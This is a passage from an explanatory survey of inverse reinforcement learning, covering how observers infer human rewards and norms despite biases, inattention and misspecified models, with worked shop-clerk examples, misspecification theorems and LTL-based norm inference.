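- The observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The network learns her planner from those and then infers her rewards in the rest.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts planner and rewards together to fit her.

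They tested both on twelve simulated demonstrators moving around small grids. Six chose without random noise: one was optimal, and the others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. An optimal planner then pursues the inferred rewards, and the score is the share of the maximum reward it earns. Averaging the published scores within each group of six gives the following.

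| How the observer models the demonstrator | No random noise | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner, assumed close to optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

An observer that learned the demonstrator's planner did not have to guess whether the demonstrator was noisy. Learning the planner helped most with noisy demonstrators who were subject to temptation. When some rewards were known, the observer scored about 99% on these demonstrators, while the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 75 to 77%.

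For demonstrators without noise, however, an exact calculation that ignored their biases beat every network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks lose far more by only approximating good planning than they gain by learning the bias. This conclusion fits the left-hand column better than the right, where the exact calculation failed because it did not allow for noise. Better networks would reduce the loss, but the method would still need assumptions. When the researchers left out the initial training on optimal behaviour, the score for joint learning fell to 2.6%.

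All the demonstrators were simulated. Shah and colleagues also call it a very strong assumption that a person uses the same planner across tasks, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different jobs. A shop clerk, for example, may be patient with money but handle insistent customers badly.

### What the person noticed

Some departures come from overlooking something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. The probability that she plans with a particular picture is proportional to

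exp(value of acting on the picture − number of objects in it + bias)

The bias term adds a weight λ for each object of a given kind, so a driver from a warm region might have a negative weight for ice. In the toy road example, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip, and a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with λ = −10 for ice includes a patch of ice in her mental picture of the road only if doing so saves her more than 11 points. Driving over ice between two cones loses her 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average, so she usually leaves that ice out and drives straight over it. Between two parked cars, the average loss is at least 0.4 × 100 = 40 points, so she includes the ice and steers round it.

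The driver makes most of her mistakes where they lose little reward, and that pattern distinguishes inattention from a liking for ice. Banerjee and colleagues gave an ordinary IRL method the true rewards and let it fit bonuses for driving on ice, a noise level and a discount factor. The best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also largely avoided one of two icy patches that she had crossed about equally often.

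The observer can recover the weights, but must already know the driver's rewards and the kinds of object she might overlook. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered the weights for ice and cones well. The weight for parked cars was harder to recover, because the penalty for overlooking one is so large that even a strong bias rarely shows in the driving. In a second test, 12 minutes of simulated driving through real traffic scenes were enough to recover three weights. Nobody has yet tried the method on human drivers.

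*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) infers a person's rewards together with how that person understands the situation. Someone standing in a cycle lane may not know it is a cycle lane, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. The researchers studied this with mazes in which some walls had notches that a walker could pass through. In the hardest case, a walker preferred a pink goal but did not realise that the notches were openings, so she reached the pink goal in the one maze where it was accessible without them and went to a yellow goal in the other two.

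A model that inferred only rewards concluded confidently that she preferred yellow. A model that also considered whether she understood the notches chose pink, the correct answer, as did 70 of 100 human participants. In the three easier cases, 98 or 99% of participants were right. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the second model and 0.76 with the first, though four cases are few for a correlation. The instructions had told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so the study shows that people can use this explanation when someone offers it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

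The joint model had the same help, because Rane and colleagues wrote both possible ways of seeing the maze into it. They acknowledge that real situations have far too many features for this. The observer can infer that a person uses a concept only if that concept is already on its list.

An observer can mistake rule-following for an exception if their concepts differ from those of the person they observe. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, and a customer orders a coat on 1 March, receives it on 10 March and returns it on 5 April. An observer who counts from the order date concludes that the clerk accepted the coat after 35 days, five days late. But if the clerk counts from delivery, only 26 days have passed, so she applied the rule, and the observer doesn't need biases or kindness to explain her decision.

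### Someone who is still learning

A new clerk may accept some late returns and refuse others partly to find out what happens, and may change their policy as they learn. Most methods assume that a person's policy is fixed while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer while the policy is still changing. The observer sees the learner's actions but not the rewards they bring.

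A weaker assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that her average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then find her best action by guessing, at each step, that it is the one she took last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's.

A learner who always chooses her best action has no regret, but her choices don't reveal how much better that action is than the others. An estimate of her rewards can therefore stay wrong however long the observer watches.

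The stronger assumption is that the person follows the exponential rule with a known β, using estimates that approach the true values. The observer can then estimate the actions' relative values from the logarithms of how often she has chosen each one. Her early experiments affect this estimate less as the record grows. Suppose β = 1 and a clerk grants half of her first 20 late returns and 10% of the rest. After 100 returns she has granted 18, which implies an advantage of ln(82/18) ≈ 1.52 for refusing. Her settled rate of 10% implies ln 9 ≈ 2.20. After 1,000 returns the estimate is about 2.11.

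Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks to zero if the learner keeps choosing every action a reasonable share of the time. In tasks with several states, the observer recovers the long-run value of each action, and the guarantee gives little weight to states the learner seldom visits. Exceptions often occur in those states. A clerk who has seen two faulty coats in a year may still be working out what to do with them, and the theorem allows a large error there.

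### Beliefs and preferences in economics

Economists face the same problem when they estimate why people replace a machine or stop reading a serial. In their models, a choice depends on what a person wants and what she believes each action will lead to. With eight states and two actions, the pedestrian's beliefs alone have more than a hundred free parameters, but her policy gives only eight numbers from which to estimate them. An August 2026 survey by Rawat and Rust describes how researchers fix either a person's wants or her beliefs to recover the other.

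A tennis server presumably wants to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues (2025) fixed the preferences in advance, setting the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form beliefs could take, they then inferred how professional players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

More often, economists fix the beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They usually also assume a discount factor and set the reward for one action in each state, such as zero for giving up on the serial. The remaining rewards then follow from the observed choices. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed reward is wrong, predictions for new conditions can fail even though the model fits perfectly, as in the example of the pedestrian's traffic island. An analyst who sets the clerk's reward for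 refusing at zero cannot tell whether the clerk enjoys putting a faulty purchase right or dreads turning the customer away. The difference would matter if the clerk could choose when to take her lunch break, because a clerk who enjoys helping would stay to meet the customer, while one who dreads refusing might not.

### What happens to an unstated exception

A model can explain a departure from a norm as a mistake only if it includes the bias that caused it. If the clerk favours customers who share her accent without realising it, a model that allows only for temptation and false beliefs may treat this preference as one of her values. A system that acted on the inferred values would then favour the same customers deliberately.

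Learned planners can mistake biases for values or values for biases, depending on the assumption that makes learning possible. If the designer assumes the clerk is close to optimal, the easiest explanation of a regular departure from the policy is often that she values it, so the planner treats both her exception for faulty goods and her favouritism as values. The designer can instead train on cases where her goal is supposedly known. If the designer takes the written policy as that goal, every faulty coat she accepted counts as an error, and the network learns her exception as a bias and corrects for it in other cases too.

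A flexible bias term can make a genuine exception look like a lapse, even when no one has mislabelled anything. Suppose customers with faulty goods protest the loudest, so that refusing one causes the clerk an immediate loss of 2 in unpleasantness. Accepting the goods costs the shop 6 when the accounts are settled 30 days later, and she cares about that loss. With k = 1 per day, she gives it a weight of only 6/31 ≈ 0.19 when she decides, so she accepts. On this account, she values refusing, because 2 is a smaller loss than 6, and all fifteen of her decisions to accept faulty goods were lapses. A helpful system would then refuse all fifteen. But the same decisions also fit the account on which she thinks customers should not pay for the shop's faults.

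Another explanation, from an attention model, is that a torn lining distracts her from the date on the receipt. Bayesian inference penalises explanations that work only for a small part of the range their parameters can take, as it did for Alice's temptation, but the designer chooses how wide that range is.

Alice's route was informative because it showed what she chose from a distance. The clerk's manager can create the same distance by asking the clerk now how to handle faulty goods next month. Under the temptation account, the scene at the counter now weighs 2/31 ≈ 0.06 and the shop's loss 6/61 ≈ 0.10, so the clerk should say she will refuse. If faulty goods are a real exception for her, she should say she will accept them, and perhaps offer to put it in writing. Like Beth, a clerk who knew her weakness might arrange for a colleague to deal with complaints.

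If the clerk answers sincerely, this test can distinguish a lapse from a settled policy, but a settled policy may still violate the norm. A clerk who has promised her friends that she will always take their goods back would pass, and so would one who has decided that nobody should pay for a torn lining.

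## What a wrong model of the person does to the inferred values

Even a model of the clerk that allows for temptation, inattention and false beliefs will be wrong somewhere. If small errors in the model always led to small errors in the inferred values, researchers could trust the results more each time they improved the model. Whether a small error in the model has only a small effect depends on which part of the model is wrong and how researchers measure the error in the values.

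### Good predictions from a wrong model

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans write that an observer may be wrong about what a person could do, what she knew or what she was planning. An observer who overestimates what she could do may infer that she was keen to avoid an option she never had. Even identifying her actions can require guesswork. If someone attacks a pilot on video and the pilot hits back by reflex, standard software for labelling actions will treat the blow as a choice that reveals the pilot's values. This error can't be corrected from the video, which doesn't show what the pilot was thinking.

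An observer can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps resetting her passwords because she forgets them, an observer who assumes she remembers them infers that she enjoys resetting them.

Long-term plans cause a different problem, because a model that gets them wrong may still predict behaviour very well. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she likes boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal but wrongly predicts that she will rest on two of the days is right on 98%, so a method that picks the most accurate predictor will pick the first model, which gets her motive wrong. The mistake shows only when a shortcut to the goal opens up and she takes it.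 Records often leave out the goal. A website may log a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she passes or the job it leads to.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated someone with nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works, for a reward of −1, or waits. Finishing earns her a separate reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay, so a rational person who wants to write the paper does so on the first day. After she had waited six days, an observer who assumed she was rational apart from random noise was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort of writing it. She wrote it on the last day, and the observer's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the observer now attributed the whole sequence of choices to noise. An observer who also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care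 about the paper.

More data would not always help. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many hypothetical situations. They still think an AI system assisting Bob should not offer him cigarettes. They think people reach this judgement from their experience of addiction, which is hard to write into a model.

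### Treating a biased person as rational

When an optimist walks near a hole, an observer who knows she is an optimist can infer which reward she thinks is larger. An observer who assumes she is rational might conclude that she doesn't mind falling in. *Human irrationality* compares an observer who knows the type of bias with one who always assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, testing several biases in randomly generated decision problems and a simulated driving task. Some biases made inference easier for the informed observer and others made it harder, but these differences were small compared with the loss from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality.

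One of the study's examples is a short-sighted person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. She goes to a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further away. With invented numbers, suppose the near reward is worth 1 and lies three steps away, the far one is worth 10 and lies six steps away, and γ = 0.9. The discounted values are 0.73 and 5.31. With β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational person would choose the near reward with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational therefore concludes that the far reward is probably worth less than 2. An observer who knows about the four-step limit correctly remains uncertain about the far reward, because her choice gives no evidence of its value.

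### How a small departure can have a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the error in the inferred reward stays small when the model is nearly right. They measure the error in the model by the *KL divergence* between the person's true choice probabilities p and the assumed ones q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

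The sum is over all actions. The divergence is zero when the model is exactly right. If a clerk refuses 75% of late returns and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is about 0.007.

The first result, which concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal, is discouraging. For any record of behaviour, any assumed model and any threshold, however small, there is a possible person who diverges from the model by less than the threshold in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the record, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of possible rewards allows.

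Their example can be adapted to the shop. Suppose a clerk chooses what fraction of the price to refund, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 sets the fraction she favours. She is stingy, so her θ is close to 0. But she is also a billion times more likely than the model predicts to refund almost exactly the full price. If the range of refunds that counts as "almost exactly" is narrow enough, she gives one only once in a thousand decisions, and her divergence from the model is only about 0.02. If the observer sees only one decision and it is one of these refunds, the observer infers that θ is close to 1 when it is actually close to 0.

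Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the construction places the person's quirks in exactly the decisions that the observer records. A real clerk's quirks do not depend on which of her decisions are recorded.

Their second result gives conditions under which the error is bounded. If θ\* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then

expected value of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

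The average is over the situations the person meets. The result assumes that the record determines a single best-fitting reward. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least c everywhere. So once raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again.

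With unlimited data, the inferred reward is the one that best fits the record. If the true reward is at distance d from it, the true reward must fit worse by at least cd²/2 because of the curvature. But the true reward falls short of a perfect fit by only the average divergence, so cd²/2 cannot be larger than that divergence.

Suppose the clerk's true advantage for refusing is 1.39, so that with β = 1 the model predicts she will refuse 80% of late returns, but because she is tired she refuses only 75%. The observer infers an advantage of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the squared error is about 0.08. If the advantage could lie anywhere between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045 and the bound is 0.33, so the guarantee holds, with a squared error about a quarter of the bound.

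The bound is much weaker for rules that people almost always follow, because the curve is nearly flat there. If the clerk refuses 99% of returns where a correct model would have expected 99.9%, the inferred advantage falls from 6.91 to 4.60. The same 0.9-percentage-point drop from 80% lowers the estimate by less than 0.06. The observer can still tell that the clerk follows the rule, but a small error in the model greatly changes how strongly she seems to hold it, and therefore which considerations could outweigh it.

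Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up is the best choice when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

### Tests on simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested this relationship on three small grids, each with a goal worth 3 and a safer stopping place worth 1. Simulated walkers moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. The observer had to infer the goal's value and assumed neither bias. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally to the divergence between the observer's model and the walkers' behaviour.

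The results were similar in the video game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position from how simulated pilots flew. The pilots either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning the game.

Ten people then played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate their combined flights and treated it as the true human policy. As they shifted the observer's model step by step from near-optimal flying towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell.

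This supports the view that better models lead to better inferences, but the test conditions were favourable. Each step moved the model directly towards the policy that had produced the data, whereas a real improvement may correct one bias and introduce another. The observer also had to infer only one number and already knew the rest of the reward.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors each standard model tolerates when data are unlimited. The weaker of their two criteria for success requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, so that a system that cannot follow the best policy can still choose correctly among the others.

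The *maximum causal entropy* model assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Under this model, an action that keeps many good options open can be more frequent than the best action.

| What the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
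| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best action is the most frequent one in every situation | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on variety only |

The middle row shows that the inference can tolerate some errors in the noise model. A clerk who makes more slips late in her shift does not have a constant β, but an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still recover her best policy as long as she handles each kind of return correctly more often than not. The observer may still misjudge which of two mistakes is worse.

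The condition fails for many biases. Bob smokes on most days, so the observer infers that smoking is best for him. Nobody can check the condition from the record alone, because that requires knowing which action is best.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many other models should also be robust to errors of scale. If a person's behaviour changed smoothly with her rewards but did not depend on their scale, shrinking any reward towards zero would not change what she did, so every reward would produce the same behaviour as no reward. In a sensible smooth model, behaviour must therefore depend on scale for at least some rewards. In the standard models, misjudging how strongly the person responds to rewards only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

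### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities under either standard. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct values for these parameters would still give a nearly correct reward. Two years later, they proved that this is not always true.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring differences that never affect how policies compare, such as scale and potential shaping. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order at distance 0 and in opposite orders at distance 1. An observer's model of how a person chooses is *ε-robust* to another way of choosing if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one, whether the person chooses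 in that other way or exactly as the model assumes. The definition also requires that the two ways of choosing differ and that the model can account for every policy the person might follow.

*Let f(γ) be a model of behaviour with discount factor γ, and suppose that potential shaping with γ never changes the policy it predicts. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f(γ₁) is not ε-robust to f(γ₂) for any ε < 0.5. This holds in every environment where at least one choice affects what happens next, and whatever discount factor one uses to compare the rewards.*

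The optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models all satisfy the condition on shaping, and γ₁ and γ₂ can be as close together as one likes.

For example, suppose granting a late return is worth 96 to a shop clerk at once, while refusing it is worth 100 to her one step later, when the accounts come in. Nothing else matters to her. Her discount factor is 0.95, so refusing is worth 95 to her now and granting is better by 1. With β = 1, she grants 73% of the time. An observer knows about the 100 but believes that her discount factor is 0.93. To explain the same 73%, it must infer that granting is worth 93 + 1 = 94 to her.

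If the system also plans with 0.93, the two errors cancel and it favours granting, as she does. If the engineers then measure her discount factor properly and change the system's to 0.95, but keep the learned reward, granting appears to be worth 94 and refusing 95. The system therefore refuses, so correcting only one of the two errors makes its decision worse. Only one choice matters in this environment, so reversing it puts the inferred reward at distance 1 from the true one. If the assumed discount factor were wrong by only 0.001, the same reversal would require a delayed reward of more than 1,000.

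Skalse and Abate prove a parallel theorem for transition probabilities, and the pedestrian at the red light illustrates the problem. Her choices imply that waiting is worth 1.39 more to her than crossing. Suppose an accident would be 1,000 worse for her than crossing safely, and the chance of an accident when she crosses is one in a thousand. The risk then accounts for 1.00 of the difference, and if nothing else matters, the remaining 0.39 is her reluctance to break the rule. An observer who puts the risk at two in a thousand attributes 2.00 to it and must conclude, wrongly, that breaking the rule is worth 0.61 to her.

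These theorems establish what an observer can guarantee for every possible reward, not how often such errors occur. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might remove the worst cases. For example, if only a single event carried any reward, the discount factor would not affect which policies are best. But the observer would have to be sure that the true reward was in the restricted set. Skalse and Abate also leave open whether models with hyperbolic discounting, such as the one that explained Alice's stop for doughnuts, are equally sensitive.

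### Two ways of measuring the damage

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. Their bound is proportional to the error in the factor, which seems to contradict the theorem, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of about 0.95, it guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only if the observer knows the factor to within about six millionths.

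The two results are compatible because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, and they limit the size of the rewards. If no reward in the shop could exceed 100, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor could reverse the clerk's choice only when her two options were within 0.1 of each other. That reversal would lose little reward, but if no other choice mattered, it would be the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale.

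Each measure has a weakness. Skalse and Abate point out that a tiny reward and its negative are numerically very close, although maximising one leads to the opposite behaviour from maximising the other. Their own measure can treat a mistake about a near-tie as a complete failure. They prove that if the observed policy may be slightly off, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward can guarantee a distance below 1. A clerk who grants 51% of returns and one who grants 49% behave almost identically, but the model gives them opposite preferences.

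Neither clerk's behaviour can establish that she cares little about the decision, because it does not separate the size of her rewards from β. She may care a great deal about the decision and be bad at making it.

More recent work by Villin and colleagues on choosing informative environments gives a result closer to Hong and colleagues' view. They extend their guarantees to demonstrators who depart from the assumed model, for instance because the observer has the wrong β. All the guarantees about transfer to other environments still hold, but with an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality, which is how far her behaviour falls short of the best by her own reward. For a demonstrator who fits the model, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations. For a biased demonstrator, the additional error remains, because giving more demonstrations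 does not make her less biased.

Villin and colleagues can give this guarantee because they limit the size of the reward weights and measure the error by how much reward the resulting policy loses. The guarantee is useful when a skilled operator shows a robot what to do, but less useful for someone like Bob, whose behaviour may fall far short of what he values.

### What this means for rare exceptions

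Hong and colleagues' bound uses the divergence averaged over the situations a person meets, so a rare situation hardly affects it. Suppose one in a thousand late returns is late because the shop's courier lost the parcel. The clerk refuses 99% of ordinary late returns but grants 99% of the ones caused by the courier.

| Model of the clerk | Average divergence | Predicted chance that she grants a lost-parcel return |
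|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the exception, otherwise fits her overall refusal rate | 0.0045 | 1.1% |
| Includes the exception, but expects her to refuse 97% of ordinary returns | 0.0092 | 99% |

The model that leaves out the exception has half the divergence of the other model, so a method that selects models by how well they predict will pick it. A system that acts on that model will refuse nearly every customer whose parcel the courier lost. This is similar to the mistake about the 99 boring days, except that here the case that matters arises once in a thousand.

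The bound does not cover a reward with a separate weight for lost parcels. It requires a minimum curvature in every situation, but this weight has no effect on ordinary returns, so the curvature there is zero. Averaging the curvature over all situations instead would make c at most about 0.00001. With an average divergence of 0.0045, the bound would then allow an error of 30 in a weight whose true value is about 9.

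Skalse and Abate's condition for the Boltzmann model is more encouraging, because it applies to each situation separately, however rare. With unlimited data, an observer will learn that granting these returns is best as long as the clerk grants them more often than not. But a record of a hundred late returns has less than a 10% chance of containing even one of them. The observer must also have recorded why each return was late.

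Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to a person's values and concentrating on getting those right. Villin and colleagues' method could help by letting researchers give the clerk a lost-parcel case instead of waiting for a parcel to be lost. Both approaches require somebody to suspect that the cause of the delay matters and to include it among the features.

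## Norms that depend on what happened before

The exception for lost parcels was hard to learn because it was rare, but an observer who recorded the cause of each delay could still find it. Other norms depend on earlier events that no description of the present case contains. If a clerk promised a customer on Monday to take back his coat, she should take it back on Friday, even if the coat, the date and the receipt are exactly like those in a case she ought to refuse. A Markov reward gives the two cases the same value unless the state includes the promise.

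### A route with three stops

Arnold and colleagues, who described the shoplifter in ShopWorld, also constructed a case in which a Markov reward fails although every demonstration is correct. Their version is abstract, with three states and a letter for each fact that holds in them. A shuttle bus that serves a depot, a market and a station in a line has the same structure. From the depot or the station the bus can go only to the market, and from the market it can go either way. Two norms apply:

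- After the depot, the bus goes to the market and then on to the station.
- After the station, the bus goes to the market and then anywhere but the station.

A driver who follows both norms goes back and forth along the line, so at the market she heads towards the station on one visit and towards the depot on the next. An observer who records only the bus's position sees her take opposite actions in the same state.

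No Markov reward makes this behaviour the only optimal one. The most reward the bus can earn from the market onwards doesn't depend on how it got there, so a turn that is best on one visit is best on every visit. Alternating is therefore optimal only if the two turns are equally good, and in that case making the same turn every time is optimal too.

Arnold and colleagues conclude that a policy with one fixed turn breaks the norms 50% of the time. That is correct for the driver's own visits to the market, half of which call for each turn. A bus that runs on the policy does worse. If it always turns towards the station, it shuttles between the market and the station, and every turn after the first is wrong. Choosing at random does better, but a bus that turns towards the station with probability x on each visit is right on a fraction 2x(1 − x) of visits in the long run, which is never more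 than half. A policy that took the previous stop into account would get every turn right.

### A robot that needs consent

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, studied the problem in a setting where mistakes would matter more. A robot looks after a patient who sometimes signals that she wants care or that she doesn't. The norm is that the robot gives care if and only if her latest signal was consent, so the robot has to remember each signal until the next one.

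They wrote this norm in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "now and at every later step", F "now or at some later step", X "at the next step" and U "until". With shortened names, the norm is

G( (consent → (X care U withdrawal)) ∧ (withdrawal → (¬X care U consent)) )

Once the patient consents, the robot gives care at every step until she withdraws her consent, and then gives none until she consents again.

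In the simulation, the state recorded whether the robot had given care at the previous step, whether the patient was signalling consent, and whether she was withdrawing it. Each signal arrived with probability 0.1 per step. In each of 500 trials, a planner that knew the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, and an IRL algorithm inferred a reward and a policy from them. In every trial, the resulting robot acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of time steps, either giving care without consent or withholding it when the patient wanted it. The algorithm was standard at the time and came from a software library called BURLAP, so these figures may not apply to later methods.

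The state in Kasenberg and colleagues' model records enough of the past for the robot to follow the norm, although they blame the Markov assumption for the failure. The state includes the robot's previous action, so the robot can obey a signal whenever there is one and otherwise repeat that action. A robot that does this gives care exactly when it should. A reward for each combination of state and action, which the paper's definition allows, could make this policy the best one.

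The algorithm could not find such a reward because it learned only one number for each of the six states. The patient's signals are random whatever the robot does, so if the reward depends only on the state, giving care has the same expected value in every state. The best policy is then always to give care or never to give it, and either is wrong about half the time, which fits the results. The experiment therefore shows that rewards based on states alone fail, not that all Markov rewards do. A small change would restore the intended point. If the robot sometimes had to leave to recharge, its previous action would no longer show whether the patient wanted care when the robot returned.

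### Adding the past to the state

An engineer would probably handle both examples by adding the missing fact to the state, such as the bus's previous stop or the patient's last signal. Kasenberg and colleagues expect this objection and reply that neither the learner nor its designer knows in advance which facts to add. In their view, knowing which parts of the past matter to a norm nobody has yet learned is almost the same as knowing the norm.

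"Almost the same" is a little strong. If the designer knows that only the patient's last signal matters, four rules remain: always give care, never give it, follow the signal, or do the opposite. Common sense rules out three of them. It helps less with a clerk whose promises conflict with the shop's policy, because a designer who records every promise still has to learn whether a promise outranks the policy. But the reply is right that somebody must first think of promises.

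The designer could avoid choosing which past events the agent should track by putting the whole history into the state. Kasenberg and colleagues call this intractable, since the agent would never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it had learned in one state to another. That is true of a learner that treats every state separately. A recurrent neural network can treat similar histories alike, so it doesn't need the same history to recur. It carries a set of numbers from each step to the next, and training, rather than the designer, determines what those numbers retain.

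Kasenberg and colleagues concede that such a network might solve the problem, and object mainly that people could not interpret it. This is a practical objection to one kind of learner and no longer a limit on IRL, but it still matters for norms. A nurse who reads the formula for consent can check whether it ever lets the robot treat an unwilling patient, but she can't check a network's several thousand numbers in the same way.

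### Treating people alike and leaving a way out

Some norms cannot be expressed by a Markov reward even though a person can obey them without remembering anything. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. No Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

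Norms of equal treatment depend on what happened before. Suppose a clerk may accept late returns from both Ann and Ben or from neither, but must not favour one of them. If both customers come in however she treats them, the total Markov reward is a value for how she treats Ann plus a value for how she treats Ben. The totals for the two equal policies then have the same sum as the totals for the two unequal policies, because each sum contains the same four values. The two fair policies therefore cannot both be better than the two unfair ones.

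Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks are inexpressible, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or reports that none exists. In another test, they drew sets of acceptable policies at random in environments with a handful of states. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of these sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

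*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes these as limits on rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space. A larger state can remove them. If the state includes how the clerk treated the last late customer, the reward can express the norm as a penalty for treating the next late customer differently.

Memory does not help with norms about what must remain possible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call these *modal* tasks. In their main example, an agent must always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. They prove that in any single environment some Markov reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal task does, but that no single Markov reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

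For example, a shop assistant may leave her trolley in front of the side door because customers can still get out at the front. When builders close the front door, she moves the trolley. She follows the same norm throughout, which is to leave customers a way out, but a reward that treats the trolley's position as harmless fits her behaviour only while the front door is open. Observing the pedestrian at a second crossing helped to identify her motive because one reward was assumed to hold at both crossings. An observer who makes the same assumption about the assistant will find no reward that fits, or will conclude that her values changed when the builders arrived.

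### Searching for the norm itself

Kasenberg and colleagues propose *norm inference*, in which the learner searches for an LTL formula instead of a reward. It isn't enough for the demonstrations to satisfy the formula, because every possible record satisfies "the robot gives care or it doesn't". The learner therefore compares the observed conduct with random conduct:

score = violation cost of the observed policy − violation cost of a random policy

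The violation cost is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from the record for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. A very negative score means people obey the formula far more often than they would by chance. The learning algorithm is also biased towards formulas with fewer symbols.

For example, the clerk accepted fifteen of the hundred late returns because of faults and five for friends. The scores below for four candidate norms ignore discounting and assume that the random policy accepts each return with probability one half.

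| Candidate norm | Decisions of hers that break it | Expected for a coin toss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every late return | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| Refuse, except from friends | 15 | 47.5 | −32.5 |
| Refuse, except faulty goods | 5 | 42.5 | −37.5 |
| Refuse, except faulty goods and from friends | 0 | 40 | −40 |

The search drops a formula if another is better on score or length and no worse on the other. It drops the exception for friends alone, because the exception for faulty goods is equally long and scores better. The other three formulas survive, and the designer must decide how much extra length to accept for a better score. The formula that fits best includes the favouritism along with the legitimate exception, as an ordinary reward function did. Unlike the reward function, the formula can be read as a sentence, so a manager can see the words "and from friends" and cross them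 out.

Unlike a Markov reward, a formula can also refer to the past and the future. "G(promise → F accept)" requires the clerk to accept the goods at some point after any promise. Software translates each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the parts of the past relevant to the formula, and adds the automaton's state to the state of the environment. The learner therefore constructs its memory during the search. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's original version, the search used genetic programming, which improves a population of candidate formulas over many generations.

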